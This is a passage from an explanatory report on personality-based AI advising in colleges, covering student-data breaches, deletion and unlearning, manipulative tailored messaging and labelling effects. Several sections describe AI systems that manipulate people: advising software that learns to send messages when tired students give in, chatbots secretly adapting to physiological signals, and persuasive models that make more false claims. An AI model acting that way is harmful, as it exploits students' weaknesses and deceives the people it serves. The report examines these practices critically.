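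Analytics companies typically collect such data through a few lines of code that website owners add to their pages. The code runs in the student's browser, where it can record clicks, page addresses and sometimes what the student types, and send them to the analytics company. Encrypting the connection between the student and the college doesn't prevent this, because the code reads the page before encryption.

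Students can't sue under FERPA, so the claims relied mainly on wiretapping laws and an Illinois law on school records. According to the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026), in August 2025 the judge dismissed the constitutional claims and, for lack of jurisdiction, the claims against Heap, but let the rest of the case continue. After four rounds of mediation, the parties, including Heap, agreed on terms in January 2026. The judge gave preliminary approval on 27 February (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Amended Order Preliminarily Approving Class Action Settlement Agreement*, 2026).

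All the defendants deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right. PowerSchool told K-12 Dive that it doesn't sell student data or share it beyond what the district, parent or student has authorised.

The defendants agreed to pay $17.25 million. More than 10 million people who logged in between August 2021 and January 2026 may be eligible. The lawyers can ask for up to 37% of the fund. If they receive the full amount, at most $10.9 million would be left, or about a dollar each if everyone claimed. The Parent Coalition reports a lawyer's early estimate of about $50 each, which is possible only if around 2% of eligible people claim.

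The other terms may matter more to colleges:

- Heap must delete its live copies of the students' data within 10 days of final judgment, and its backups within 30.
- PowerSchool must instruct Google, Microsoft and Hotjar, another analytics company, to delete theirs.
- For two years, PowerSchool may not use third-party code in Naviance unless a new committee of its own decides that the use is lawful. The ban exempts companies that store or process data for it, such as Amazon Web Services.
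- For up to four years, Chicago's schools must get a yearly statement from vendors that handle student data, under penalty of perjury, that they believe they are complying with their contracts.

The committee is a weak safeguard because PowerSchool creates it to judge PowerSchool's own software. The yearly statement is stronger because someone has to investigate before signing it.

The settlement's duties to delete data begin only with a final judgment, and it is unclear whether the judge has approved the settlement. The final hearing was due on 10 June, but K-12 Dive later gave the date as 19 August, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the settlement was not expected to be final before August.

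### The Canvas breach

Thousands of schools and universities use Canvas to run courses. Instructure, the company that makes Canvas, reports in its *Incident Fact Sheet* (2026) that it detected an intruder on 29 April, after the intruder had taken data. The criminal group ShinyHunters claimed responsibility. The intruder got in through the free accounts that Instructure offers to individual teachers, and on 7 May used a second weakness to change the pages some users saw when they logged in. Instructure says it stopped the second attack after about ten minutes and that the attackers took no more data.

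The stolen data included usernames, email addresses, course names, enrolment information and messages. Instructure found no sign that the thieves took course content, students' submitted work or passwords.

Instructure's public statements don't give the number of people affected. ShinyHunters claimed the breach affected hundreds of millions of users at nearly 9,000 institutions, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Seeks Information from Canvas Developer After Cyberattacks Impact Schools* (2026). The often-quoted figure of 275 million comes from a breach listing in Wisconsin. If it is right, the Canvas breach accounts for nearly 80% of the people affected by American breaches counted for the first half of the year in the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026). Some early totals were too broad. The University of Puget Sound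 (2026) was on the list of more than 8,000 affected institutions until Instructure's review found that its data was not involved.

Of the data stolen in the breach, the messages are the most like a trait profile. At Portland State University, the thieves got messages but not the account data (*Cybersecurity Incident*, 2026). The University of Melbourne's *Canvas LMS cybersecurity incident* (2026) reports that they took messages from 2019 to May 2026. Students often write to teachers to explain late work, so some of those messages probably mention illness or a family crisis. Melbourne now reminds students not to send health information through Canvas.

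Someone who stole students' advising messages would struggle to infer personality from most of them, because models do that badly from ordinary text. But some messages reveal sensitive information directly, as when a student writes that she has started antidepressants. A stolen table of neuroticism scores would be worse in one respect, since it would also cover students who had never mentioned their health to anyone.

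Deleting messages sooner would have reduced the harm. Assuming Melbourne's students sent messages at a steady rate, the thieves would have got about a seventh as many if Canvas had deleted them after a year.

On 11 May Instructure announced an agreement with the attackers. Instructure's *Security Incident Update & FAQs* (2026) says that they returned the data and supplied "shred logs" as confirmation that they had destroyed it. It also concedes that there is never complete certainty with criminals, and Portland State notes that it can't verify Instructure's account. Even after returning the data, the attackers could still have a copy. The damage so far seems limited, at least in Britain, where *Canvas breach hit 160 UK unis but caused limited damage* (Scroxton, 2026) reports effects at more than 150 institutions.

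#### Other education breaches

According to the law firm Reed Smith, the hacking group ShinyHunters specialises in attacking companies that serve many organisations, so that one break-in reaches thousands of victims. A college can therefore secure its own systems well and still lose its students' data through a supplier. In October 2026, Blume, Khouri and Kaleem (2026), in *Hackers Steal Personal Data of Millions of California Students in Massive Breach*, reported a theft from Educational Testing Service, which runs California's school tests. The victims included former pupils. PowerSchool faces a separate lawsuit over a December 2024 breach that allegedly exposed the data of 50 million students and teachers.

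Regulators have penalized poor security for student data. In December 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced an order against Illuminate Education, whose 2021 breach exposed the data of more than 10 million students. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Canvas Gets Schooled* reports that the FTC's allegations included storing student data in plain text. The intruder used the login of an employee who had left more than three and a half years earlier. Illuminate also reached a $5.1 million settlement with California, Connecticut and New York.

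### Limiting the damage in advance

The safest option is to delete the score after using it. The software scores Owen's 12 answers, suggests a combination of reminders and schedules, and deletes both the answers and the score. Anyone who later steals or snoops through the records finds only the settings. Those settings still reveal a little. Suppose 37% of students score low on conscientiousness, and 70% of them end up with the week-by-week schedule, compared with 30% of everyone else. A student on that schedule then has a 58% chance of being a low scorer. The main drawback of deletion is that the college can't later check the score for mistakes or explain the suggestion to Owen. Colleges also can't delete everything when the use is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which requires them to keep the system's logs for at least six months.

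The software could instead calculate the score on the student's own phone or laptop and send the college only the chosen settings. Any phone can do the arithmetic. A breach at the vendor then wouldn't expose Owen's answers, and the vendor couldn't reuse them. But he would lose the score if he changed phones, and a flatmate who borrowed his laptop might find it. The college also couldn't check whether the questionnaire was failing for some groups unless volunteers sent in their scores.

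If the college must store scores, it can keep them in a separate database under random codes and have a different office hold the list that matches codes to names. A thief would then have to break into both. Separate storage also keeps Owen's scores out of his file when he transfers to another college. However, the college has to run a second system, and random codes protect people less than they appear to. Each of the five traits on the full BFI-2 has 49 possible totals, which makes about 282 million combinations. Nearly every student in a university of 10,000 would have a unique combination, so anyone with another copy of the scores that included names could identify the students. Storing only one trait, in three broad bands, mostly removes that risk but makes the advice cruder.

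Limiting access by role protects against snooping and stolen logins. If 40 advisers can each open all 10,000 profiles, one stolen login exposes all of them, compared with 250 if each adviser can open only her own students' profiles. Better still, advisers could see the AI's suggestion without the trait score, although they would then find the suggestion harder to explain. After the Canvas breach, Federal Student Aid's *Technology Security Alert* (2026) advised institutions to require a second proof of identity at login and to disable unused accounts, which might have stopped the intruder at Illuminate.

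An expiry date limits how many profiles a university keeps. A university with 10,000 students and 2,500 newcomers a year that never deletes profiles would have 35,000 after ten years, 25,000 of them belonging to people who had left. If it deletes each profile at the end of the academic year, it never holds more than 10,000. Students then have to answer 12 questions again each year, and researchers who want to follow people over time need separate permission. The software must erase expired scores, not just hide them from the adviser's screen.

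#### What to put in the vendor's contract

A vendor's assurance that the college "owns" its data doesn't settle who may use it. The contract should cover:

- **Purpose.** The vendor uses the scores only for the advice the student agreed to, with no exception for "improving our services".
- **Training.** The vendor doesn't train any model on the answers, scores, inferred traits or chats. This includes "de-identified" copies, since exact scores can identify people.
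- **Other companies.** The vendor names every company that can receive the data and puts no analytics code on the questionnaire pages.
- **Deletion.** Live copies go within 10 days and backups within 30, as in the Naviance settlement.
- **Sale.** The same terms bind any company that buys the vendor.
- **Proof.** The vendor signs a yearly statement of compliance, and the college can inspect its systems.

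These terms protect against secondary use, but getting them takes money and bargaining power. A small college may find that a large vendor won't change its standard contract, in which case the college should not send that vendor trait scores. The terms also do little unless someone checks that the vendor follows them.

| Choice | Theft from a server | Analytics code on the page | Staff who snoop | Reuse by the vendor |
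|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep no score after use | Strong protection | None | Strong | Some |
| Calculate on the student's device | Strong | None | Strong | Strong |
| Store separately | Some | None | Strong | None |
| Limit access by role | Some | None | Strong | None |
| Set an expiry date | Some | None | Some | Some |
| Bind the vendor by contract | Little | Strong, if someone checks | None | Strong, if someone checks |

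Most of these choices don't stop analytics code from copying an answer while the student is giving it. Staff can test for this in a few minutes by opening the questionnaire in a browser, turning on the browser's log of network traffic, filling in some answers and looking for connections to other companies. The vendor should have to explain each connection.

### What deletion can't undo

Even ordinary deletion takes planning, because backups keep copies of deleted records. If the university keeps backups for 90 days, a score it deletes in June stays in them until September. If staff restore an old backup after a crash in July, they also restore the score. The university therefore needs to keep a list of deleted records, identified only by code, and delete those records again after every restoration.

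Removing a student from a trained model is much harder. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to fit all the examples at once, so no single number contains Owen's answers. For a simple model, such as the averages used to compare students, the university can remove Owen's data and recalculate in seconds. But a large language model can memorise parts of its training text. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, including names, phone numbers and email addresses, even though each passage appeared in only one training document.

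The reliable remedy is to train the model again without the student's data, which can take a lot of computing. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method that takes less. The developer divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove Owen's data, the developer retrains only the model trained on it, which takes about a tenth of the computing. But each model learns from less data, and the method saves little computing if many students leave together. If 50 students withdraw in the same month and their data are spread at random, the chance that any given model won't need retraining is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

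Other methods adjust the finished model so that it appears to forget information that may still be there. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods on language models. With methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities, the models retained about 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose. That rose to 83% when the researchers compressed the models by storing their numbers less precisely, a common way to make them cheaper to run.

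Regulators sometimes order companies to delete the model itself. In 2023 the FTC required Edmodo, an education platform, to delete models and algorithms it had built with children's data collected without proper permission. A college can't count on such an order, and a vendor with thousands of customers won't delete its main model because one student withdrew consent.

Deletion is far simpler if the model is never trained on trait data. A language model can use Owen's score from a request to draft his schedule without retaining it, because processing a request doesn't change the model. Deleting the score then removes it from future advice, unless the vendor has saved the request in its logs or added it to a later training set.

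Deleting a profile can't reverse what people have already done with the score, and an adviser who has seen the score will remember some of it. If Owen dropped organic chemistry in October because the software suggested he take four courses, erasing his profile in November won't put him back in the class. The university could at least give him priority for a place next term.

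## Writing tailored advice without manipulating the student

Once Owen agrees to share his score, the software can use it to change what he reads and which choices he sees. Some changes leave every option easy to choose, while others come close to choosing for him. The table ranks them by how much they narrow his choice, starting with the least.

| What changes | Example | What Owen can still do |
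|---|---|---|
| Timing | A reminder arrives two weeks before registration closes, not three days | Anything |
| Amount | He gets three reminders instead of one | Anything, though repeated messages are harder to ignore |
| Wording | "A fifth course adds nine hours a week" or "A fifth course keeps you on track to graduate" | Anything, but one side of the choice stands out |
| Order of options | Four-course plans appear above five-course plans | Anything, if he keeps reading |
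| Recommendation | "We suggest four courses" | Anything, but he has to disagree with the college |
| Default | The software puts four courses in his basket unless he changes it | Anything, but he has to act |
| Available options | Five-course plans don't appear | Only what is left |

Defaults need particular care because many people stick with them, as the organ donation experiment showed. A trait-based default would probably have the most effect on students low in conscientiousness, who are the least likely to get round to changing it. The college might then take their inaction as a sign that four courses suited them.

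A change near the top of the table can still influence a student unfairly. For example, the software might send Owen a reminder at eleven at night because it predicts he will be too tired to argue. He would still have all his options, but the timing would take advantage of his tiredness.

### What counts as manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion. An adviser persuades Owen if she shows him how many hours five courses will take and lets him weigh that. She coerces him if she threatens to cancel his scholarship unless he drops one. The threat leaves him no acceptable alternative, but he knows what is happening. She manipulates him if she influences his decision in a way he doesn't notice, usually by exploiting a weakness in how he makes decisions, such as a habit of choosing the quickest option.

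Susser and colleagues consider an influence manipulative only if someone deliberately hides it. Exploiting a weakness and targeting a particular person help the hidden influence work, and closer targeting makes the practice more worrying. Susser and colleagues also define manipulative practices as strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people, so a college doesn't have to wait for proof that students changed their minds to call a practice manipulative.

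Susser and colleagues' clearest example of manipulation is a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described how the company could tell when teenagers felt "stressed", "anxious" or "useless". They would consider it undoubtedly manipulative if advertisers used that information to time their ads, though Facebook denied offering such targeting. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, claimed to have modelled the Big Five traits of every American adult. One of its founders said the aim was to "target their inner demons", but nobody knows how well this worked.

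A good result doesn't make hidden influence acceptable. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that she should drink less. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, without telling her why. She stays sober that evening, which she agrees is better, but her friends have still manipulated her. Similarly, a college can't excuse hidden influence by pointing to higher grades. Hidden influence might be justified in an emergency, but choosing courses is rarely an emergency.

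The philosopher Anne Barnhill thinks manipulation can be open, and counts blatant guilt trips as an example. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip either can resist it, so the decision is still hers, or can't, so it is coercion. That seems too simple for advising, because an anxious student may see that an email is meant to scare her and still lie awake over it. Whether or not this counts as manipulation, a college shouldn't exploit a student's weakness, even openly.

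Requiring intent leaves another gap. Software that tries out hundreds of messages might learn that disorganised students accept a lighter load when the message arrives late at night, even though no one planned this. The college still chose what the software should maximise, and staff who see the pattern and leave it in place are making a decision. It is safer for people to write and approve a fixed set of messages and for the software only to choose among them.

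### The defence of nudging

Defenders of nudging point out that nobody can present a choice without influencing it. A course list has to start with some course. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, use the example of a cafeteria, where people tend to take whatever food is closest. Since the food has to go somewhere, they argue, the manager may as well put the fruit at eye level.

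Sunstein accepts that some nudges are manipulative but thinks most aren't. He calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity to reflect. He rejects secrecy as the test because it is hard to say what would have to be disclosed. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets doesn't also explain the psychology of fear, and few people would call the pictures manipulative because that explanation is missing.

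Susser and colleagues answer that people don't need to know the psychology, as long as their ordinary assumptions are correct. Smokers correctly assume that health officials want them to stop. If they learned that the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings in order to turn smokers into drinkers, they would rightly feel manipulated.

Students assume that advice about courses is based on their records and the degree rules, and that it is meant to help them. A college can use these assumptions to decide what it has to tell students about a message. A reminder sent to everyone a week before registration closes needs no explanation, but students have to know if a reminder depends on their personality score, because they wouldn't expect that.

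The cafeteria comparison also fails for tailored advice. The fruit is at eye level for everyone, so any customer can notice it, complain or compare notes with a friend. If each customer saw shelves arranged around their own weaknesses, nobody could see the pattern. Most of the nudges that Thaler and Sunstein recommend apply to everyone, so their defence doesn't automatically cover trait-based ones.

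### Testing a message before sending it

A college can test a tailored message by adding the reason for the tailoring and asking whether the student would still accept the message. A student would accept "We're writing early because you told us you like to plan ahead" but not "We're writing late because people like you give in when they're tired."

A message can keep working after people learn that it targets their personality, so asking whether it would still work after disclosure is not a reliable test for manipulation. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, ran three studies of 432 to 669 people who scored high or low on openness. Each person rated 15 political advertisements from Facebook. Ten suited the person's level of openness, and five of those came with a pop-up warning that someone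 had probably tailored the text to appeal to them. People found the tailored advertisements more persuasive than the others, and the warning made no meaningful difference. The studies were large enough to detect a drop of 5% in persuasiveness, so this is fairly good evidence that a warning doesn't protect people.

Telling people that a chatbot is using their personal data may affect how persuasive they think it is more than how much it changes their opinions. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people wore a virtual-reality headset and argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side on everyday topics. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to adapt its tone. People rated it 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had this information. After the researchers told them about the sensors,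 the advantage fell to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that the chatbot became worse at changing their opinions. The study was small, and the disclosure always came halfway through, so tiredness or practice could explain the fall in ratings.

In Wei and colleagues' study, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question when it was adapting, compared with 92% when it wasn't. Colleges could track how often their own advising chatbots ask questions, since a chatbot that stops asking them may have started telling students what to do.

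#### Whose interest the message serves

The college should also ask who gains if the student does what the message suggests. Uber sent drivers who tried to log off messages saying, for example, that they were $10 away from earning $330. The total was arbitrary, and Uber gained from having more cars on the road. Susser and colleagues judge that these messages were not manipulative, because drivers could see what Uber was doing. They would worry if Uber timed the messages for when a driver's bills were due.

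Colleges have similar conflicts of interest. Suppose Owen's degree requires 40 courses. He would finish in eight terms taking five courses a term, or in ten taking four. A college that charges by the term would collect 25% more in fees from him if its software steered him towards four. A college whose government assessment or ranking depends on how many students graduate on time has a reason to push him towards five. Neither recommendation is necessarily wrong, but a college should check advice more carefully when it suits the college's finances.

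Retention rates can distort advice too. If a vendor measures success by how many students enrol again, advising a student to transfer somewhere better or take a term off counts as a failure. The college can search a year of messages for that kind of advice. If thousands of students got advice and the software never suggested leaving, pausing or taking a cheaper summer course elsewhere, it probably puts the college's interests ahead of the students'.

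### Do messages matched to a trait persuade people?

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) provides the best-known field evidence, from three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook didn't let advertisers choose an audience by personality, so the campaigns used "Likes" as a proxy. People who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

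In a campaign for a British beauty retailer, women were 1.54 times as likely to buy something after an advertisement that matched their personality as after one that didn't, though matching made no difference to clicks. Only 390 of the 3.1 million women reached bought anything, so matching produced about one extra sale for every 19,000 women. In a campaign for a crossword app, matching made people 1.31 times as likely to install it, but the effect came almost entirely from people low in openness. In the last campaign, for a puzzle game, people who saw an advertisement written for introverts ("Phew! Hard day?") were 1.15 times as likely to install the game as people who saw the company's usual one.

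#### The dispute over Facebook's delivery

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to advertisements. The researchers chose the audience, but Facebook's software determined who in it saw which advertisement, and it favours people who seem likely to respond. Suppose the quiet advertisement did well among women who often buy make-up online, and the software then showed it mostly to them. It would sell more, whether or not it suited introverts.

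The crossword campaign shows how uneven delivery was. Among people low in openness, the matching advertisement reached 18,210 people and the other reached 8,926. Random assignment with equal shares would not have produced such a gap, though the gap doesn't prove that the two groups differed in anything but size.

Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's software was highly unlikely to explain their results, because they had found the same pattern after allowing for age in the beauty campaign, and for age and gender in the crossword campaign. But Facebook has far more data on its users than age and gender. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) supports the critics, warning that a platform's comparisons of advertisements don't support the same conclusions as randomised experiments. The figure of 1.54 is therefore a doubtful guide to the effect of matching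 itself.

#### Experiments with language models

Researchers avoid the delivery problem when they decide who sees what. In a 2024 paper, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, people rated iPhone advertisements that a language model had written for different personalities. They also said how much they would pay for the phone, though nobody had to buy one. After an advertisement written for extraverts, people who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more. The equivalent figure for openness was $19, which was not quite statistically significant.

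Many of these experiments ask people how persuasive a message seems, but a message can seem persuasive without changing anyone's mind. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, which used such ratings in four studies, cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between ratings of persuasiveness and people's attitudes or intentions. The ratings are therefore a rough guide to whether a message persuades.

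Studies of personal information other than personality disagree more. The review *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an experiment with 900 people in which GPT-4 was given its debate opponents' personal details. Its odds of persuading them were 81.2% higher than those of a human debater without the details. This figure reflects GPT-4's own advantage as well as the effect of the personal information. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored and general messages that were both written by GPT-4. Messages fitted to people's demographics and politics moved their opinions by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for the best general message, a difference that could easily be chance. Using nine personal details worked no better than using one.

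The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models argue about British politics with 76,977 people. Personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect on average, and no method of personalising added more than one. Telling the model to give facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive, about five times the average gain from personalisation. A message packed with relevant information apparently persuades most people better than one tailored to them.

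These results don't rule out an effect of matching messages to personality, because neither of Hackenburg's studies used Big Five scores. Hackenburg and Margetts also accept, in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), that better models or other methods might benefit more from personal data. But anyone who expects a trait score to make a message much more persuasive should explain why it would help so much more than age, politics and a person's own account of their views.

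#### What happens when the score is wrong

A message tailored to the wrong kind of person can be less persuasive than a general one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested appeals for donations. Personalised messages beat general ones in only one of its two studies, and messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. In Hackenburg and Margetts' experiment, messages based on false details were about half as persuasive as the best general message.

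A college can work out how accurate its scores need to be. If a correctly matched message gains g compared with a general one, and a wrongly matched message loses l, then tailoring helps on average only if:

share of correct matches > l / (g + l)

If a wrong match does twice as much harm as a right one does good (an invented ratio), more than two-thirds of matches must be correct for tailoring to help overall. None of the chatbot studies described earlier reached that accuracy when sorting people into above or below the median on a trait, but a good questionnaire would.

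### Repeated advice from a trusted source

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most persuasion studies use one-off situations, such as rating a single text, and that only one of the studies it covered had tested personalisation. An advising system, by contrast, may write to a student every week for four years.

Small effects could add up over that time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, between 36% and 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If 40% of a message's effect survives each month, fading at a steady rate, and every new message works as well as the last, monthly messages would build up to 1.7 times the effect of one message, and weekly messages to about five times. The true figures are probably lower, because students get tired of emails. Even so, a college can't conclude that a long series of tailored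 messages is harmless from a test of just one.

The models in the same study also changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more in conversation than with a 200-word message. A college that replaces its reminder emails with a chatbot should therefore recheck the advice, even if the recommendation is worded the same.

Trust makes the problem worse. A student who asks which courses to take expects help and has little reason to be on guard, whereas people who see an advertisement know that someone wants to sell them something and can discount it. The college also controls the registration page, the deadlines and the permission to take a fifth course, so it can reinforce its advice in ways an advertiser can't.

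The research does offer an honest way to persuade students, which is to give them relevant facts. But when Hackenburg and colleagues made models more persuasive, the models also made more false claims. An advising chatbot should take hours, prerequisites and drop rates from the college's records, and staff should check a sample of its messages for made-up numbers.

### Four versions of Owen's workload advice

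Suppose Owen's college now has to tell him what taking five courses would involve.

**Neutral information**

> Five courses will take about 45 hours a week. With your 20 hours at work, that makes 65. Four courses would bring it down to 56, but you would have to make up the fifth in summer or later to graduate on time. You can register for either.

This is persuasion at most, since Owen can check and weigh every number himself. No wording is perfectly neutral, and starting with the hours makes the workload stand out. But the message also gives the downside of taking four courses, and any student with Owen's timetable and job would get the same one.

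**Trait-informed support**

> Five courses will take about 45 hours a week. With your 20 hours at work, that makes 65. Four courses would bring it down to 56, but you would have to make up the fifth in summer or later to graduate on time. You can register for either. You let us use your questionnaire, and your answers suggest that you sometimes find it hard to get started, though we may be wrong. Would you like a week-by-week plan for four courses or five?

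Because of his score, Owen gets an offer of help and loses no options. He knows why he received the offer and can refuse it, and any other student can ask for the same plan. The message doesn't recommend four courses based on his personality, because nobody has shown that students like him do better with four. The college also doesn't make more money if he accepts.

**Trait-exploiting pressure**

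> Registration closes at midnight. The form for a fifth course takes about 40 minutes, so you would need to start now. Or you can tap here for four courses and be done.

Suppose everything in this message is true. The software sent it at eleven at night because Owen's score suggested that he wouldn't have started the form and would choose the easiest option. The college charges by the term, so it makes more money if he does. If the college had explained the timing, the message would have read, "We waited until now because students with your score rarely finish the form", and Owen would have been furious. Under Susser and colleagues' definition, this is manipulation even though the message is true. The college could have sent the same facts two weeks earlier, when they would have helped him.

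**Hidden change of options**

> Here are the plans that fit your degree. Pick the one you like best.

Below the message are three plans, each with four courses. A student with the same record and a higher conscientiousness score would also see plans with five courses. This message is the friendliest and the worst, because Owen thinks he is seeing all his options and so can't object to the missing ones. Removing options goes beyond a nudge, and it breaks Borchers and colleagues' rule against using traits to keep students out of courses.

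The college could list the four-course plans first, explain why, and put the five-course plans directly below. To check that tailoring doesn't remove any plans, staff can give two test accounts the same record and opposite trait scores, then compare the lists.

The pressure and the missing plans might both be legal in the EU, where the ban on manipulative AI covers only cases of significant harm, so a college needs a stricter standard than the law.

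### Deadline pressure on anxious students

Owen isn't a worrier, so a frightening message would probably have little effect on him. Leila, an invented classmate, scores high on neuroticism. Suppose the software sends her this:

> Only 6 days left! Students who fall behind now often fail. Don't let it happen to you.

There is an argument for sending it. In the workload study, students high in neuroticism got better grades in heavier terms even if they were disorganised. Borchers and colleagues suggest that stress-driven effort may partly explain this. The French study also linked neuroticism directly to better grades. The deadline is real, Leila wants to do well, and plenty of parents and sports coaches use the same method. A college that looked only at grades might find that the method worked.

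But none of these studies tested urgent messages. Their results are correlations, and a student who already worries enough to study may gain nothing from more worry. The French study also linked neuroticism to worse grades through stress, which an urgent message is likely to increase. Grades also wouldn't show any harm to Leila's sleep or health.

Even if the message raised Leila's grades, the college shouldn't use her score to choose it. The college would be using her tendency to worry to get around her judgement, as the martini drinker's friends used the drinker's worry about her weight. Leila would be unlikely to accept the message if it began by saying the college sent it because she scares easily.

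The gentler presentation that Borchers and colleagues suggest for worriers is kinder, but it can go wrong too. If the software protects Leila from a deadline so well that she doesn't notice it, she may lose her place in organic chemistry. The same thing happened in the feedback experiment with Japanese pupils, where encouraging messages often left out the advice. The college can change the tone of a message, but every student needs the date and the consequences of missing it:

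> Registration closes on Friday at 5 p.m. If you miss the deadline, you may lose your place in a full course. Registering takes about 20 minutes, and you can save your choices and finish later.

This message suits students whether or not they worry, so the college can send it to everyone without needing neuroticism scores.

Some students say they can't work without pressure, and they may be right. The college can offer sterner reminders as a setting that anyone can choose. A student who picks it knows why the messages sound severe, and the college doesn't need to know her personality. The reminders should contain no false deadlines or exaggerated risks of failing. The setting should also expire at the end of term, because a student who asked for pressure in September may not be able to cope with it by December.

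## Checking for labelling and unequal treatment

Trait-based advice can harm students in two ways even if a college gets their consent, stores their scores safely and writes honest messages. A label such as "disorganised" may lead a student to attempt less or an adviser to expect less of them. The software may also make more mistakes about some groups of students than others, or help some groups less.

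### What a label does to expectations

Suppose Owen's adviser reads "low conscientiousness" in his file before they meet. When he mentions a late lab report, she may see it as typical of him, though she would blame another student's late report on a bad week. She may also decide not to tell him about a demanding summer placement. Jussim (2007), in *Teacher Expectations*, separates two effects of a mistaken expectation: bias, which changes only how the teacher judges the student, and self-fulfilling prophecy, in which the student does worse because of how the teacher treats him. Self-fulfilling prophecies are hard to measure because expectations also come true when they were already accurate.

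The best-known evidence is the 1968 Pygmalion study, in which Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that certain pupils, actually picked at random, were about to "bloom". Those pupils gained more IQ points over the year than the others, especially in the early grades. Critics noticed some strange scores, including one "bloomer" who went from 17 to 110 and another who went from 133 to 202. Without the five oddest cases, the difference disappears. Only about a third of later attempts to show such an effect succeeded, though that is more than the one in twenty expected by chance. According to Jussim, a 1978 analysis of 345 experiments found an average effect equal to a correlation of about 0.30.

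Those experiments deliberately misled people. In ordinary classrooms, teachers normally base their expectations on past grades, and the effects are smaller. A book chapter by Jussim, also called *Teacher Expectations*, finds that most effects fall between 0.10 and 0.20. The simple average is 0.17, but it drops to 0.07 when larger studies count for more, probably because small studies that find nothing rarely get published. Jussim attributes two-thirds to three-quarters of the link between teachers' expectations and pupils' later achievement to the expectations being accurate. The 2005 review by Jussim and Harber, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies*, concludes that the effects are typically small and more likely to fade than to build up.

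Later work mostly agrees. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*, Hill and Jones (2021) used records from North Carolina, where teachers rate each pupil's mastery on a four-level scale. Some teachers are consistently more optimistic than others, so Hill and Jones could follow the same pupil from an optimistic teacher to a less optimistic one. An expectation one level higher raised test scores by about 0.07 standard deviations, but the gain didn't last into later years. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies in the classroom*, Gentrup, Lorenz and colleagues (2020) studied 1,026 German first-graders and linked unduly low expectations to lower achievement only in reading.

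Popular accounts in which a teacher's belief determines whether a child succeeds or fails are therefore exaggerated. With an effect of 0.1, a label that lowered an adviser's expectations by one standard deviation would lower the student's achievement by 0.1 standard deviations. If grades at the student's college have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, that is a drop of 0.06 grade points.

The effects in advising might still be worse than these averages, since none of the studies concerned advisers or personality scores. Jussim and Harber think powerful self-fulfilling prophecies may occur among students from stigmatised groups. Jussim also finds that diagnostic labels such as ADHD often shape teachers' expectations strongly, presumably because they seem scientific, and a score from a validated questionnaire has some of the same authority. Prophecies are stronger when the teacher doesn't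 yet know the pupil, so advisers may rely on a trait score most with new students. Those are also the students the college has the best reason to collect scores for, since a score would add most to their files. Students also often keep one adviser for years, and Hill and Jones found a larger effect in the second year when a pupil had the same teacher twice.

An adviser can also make a label come true without changing anyone's grades. If she recommends four courses every term because of Owen's score, and he agrees, his record will never include a term with five. The next adviser, or the next version of the software, may treat four as his limit.

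A college can measure how much a label sways its advisers. It could give 40 advisers ten invented student files each and add "low conscientiousness" to a random half of them. Because the label is assigned at random, any difference in recommended credits between files with and without it comes from the label or from chance. If recommendations have a standard deviation of two credits, 400 judgements give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 credits. If the label sways advisers, the file should record only what Owen asked for, such as "wants a week-by-week plan".

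### Why students may believe the label

Students can also apply a wrong label to themselves. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes giving each student in his introductory psychology class a supposedly individual personality sketch. All the sketches were identical, and most of the text came from a newsstand astrology book. Dickson and Kelly, in *The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment*, report that the students rated the sketch 4.3 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and only five rated it below 4.

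People respond to AI in much the same way. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024), participants generally found invented predictions about their own behaviour convincing, whether they were told the predictions came from an AI, an astrologer or a personality test. A follow-up, *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), found that people judged positive predictions more valid and more personal. Students will therefore probably leave a flattering mistake uncorrected. They may argue more with an unflattering one, but a first-year who already doubts herself could take it as confirmation of her doubts.

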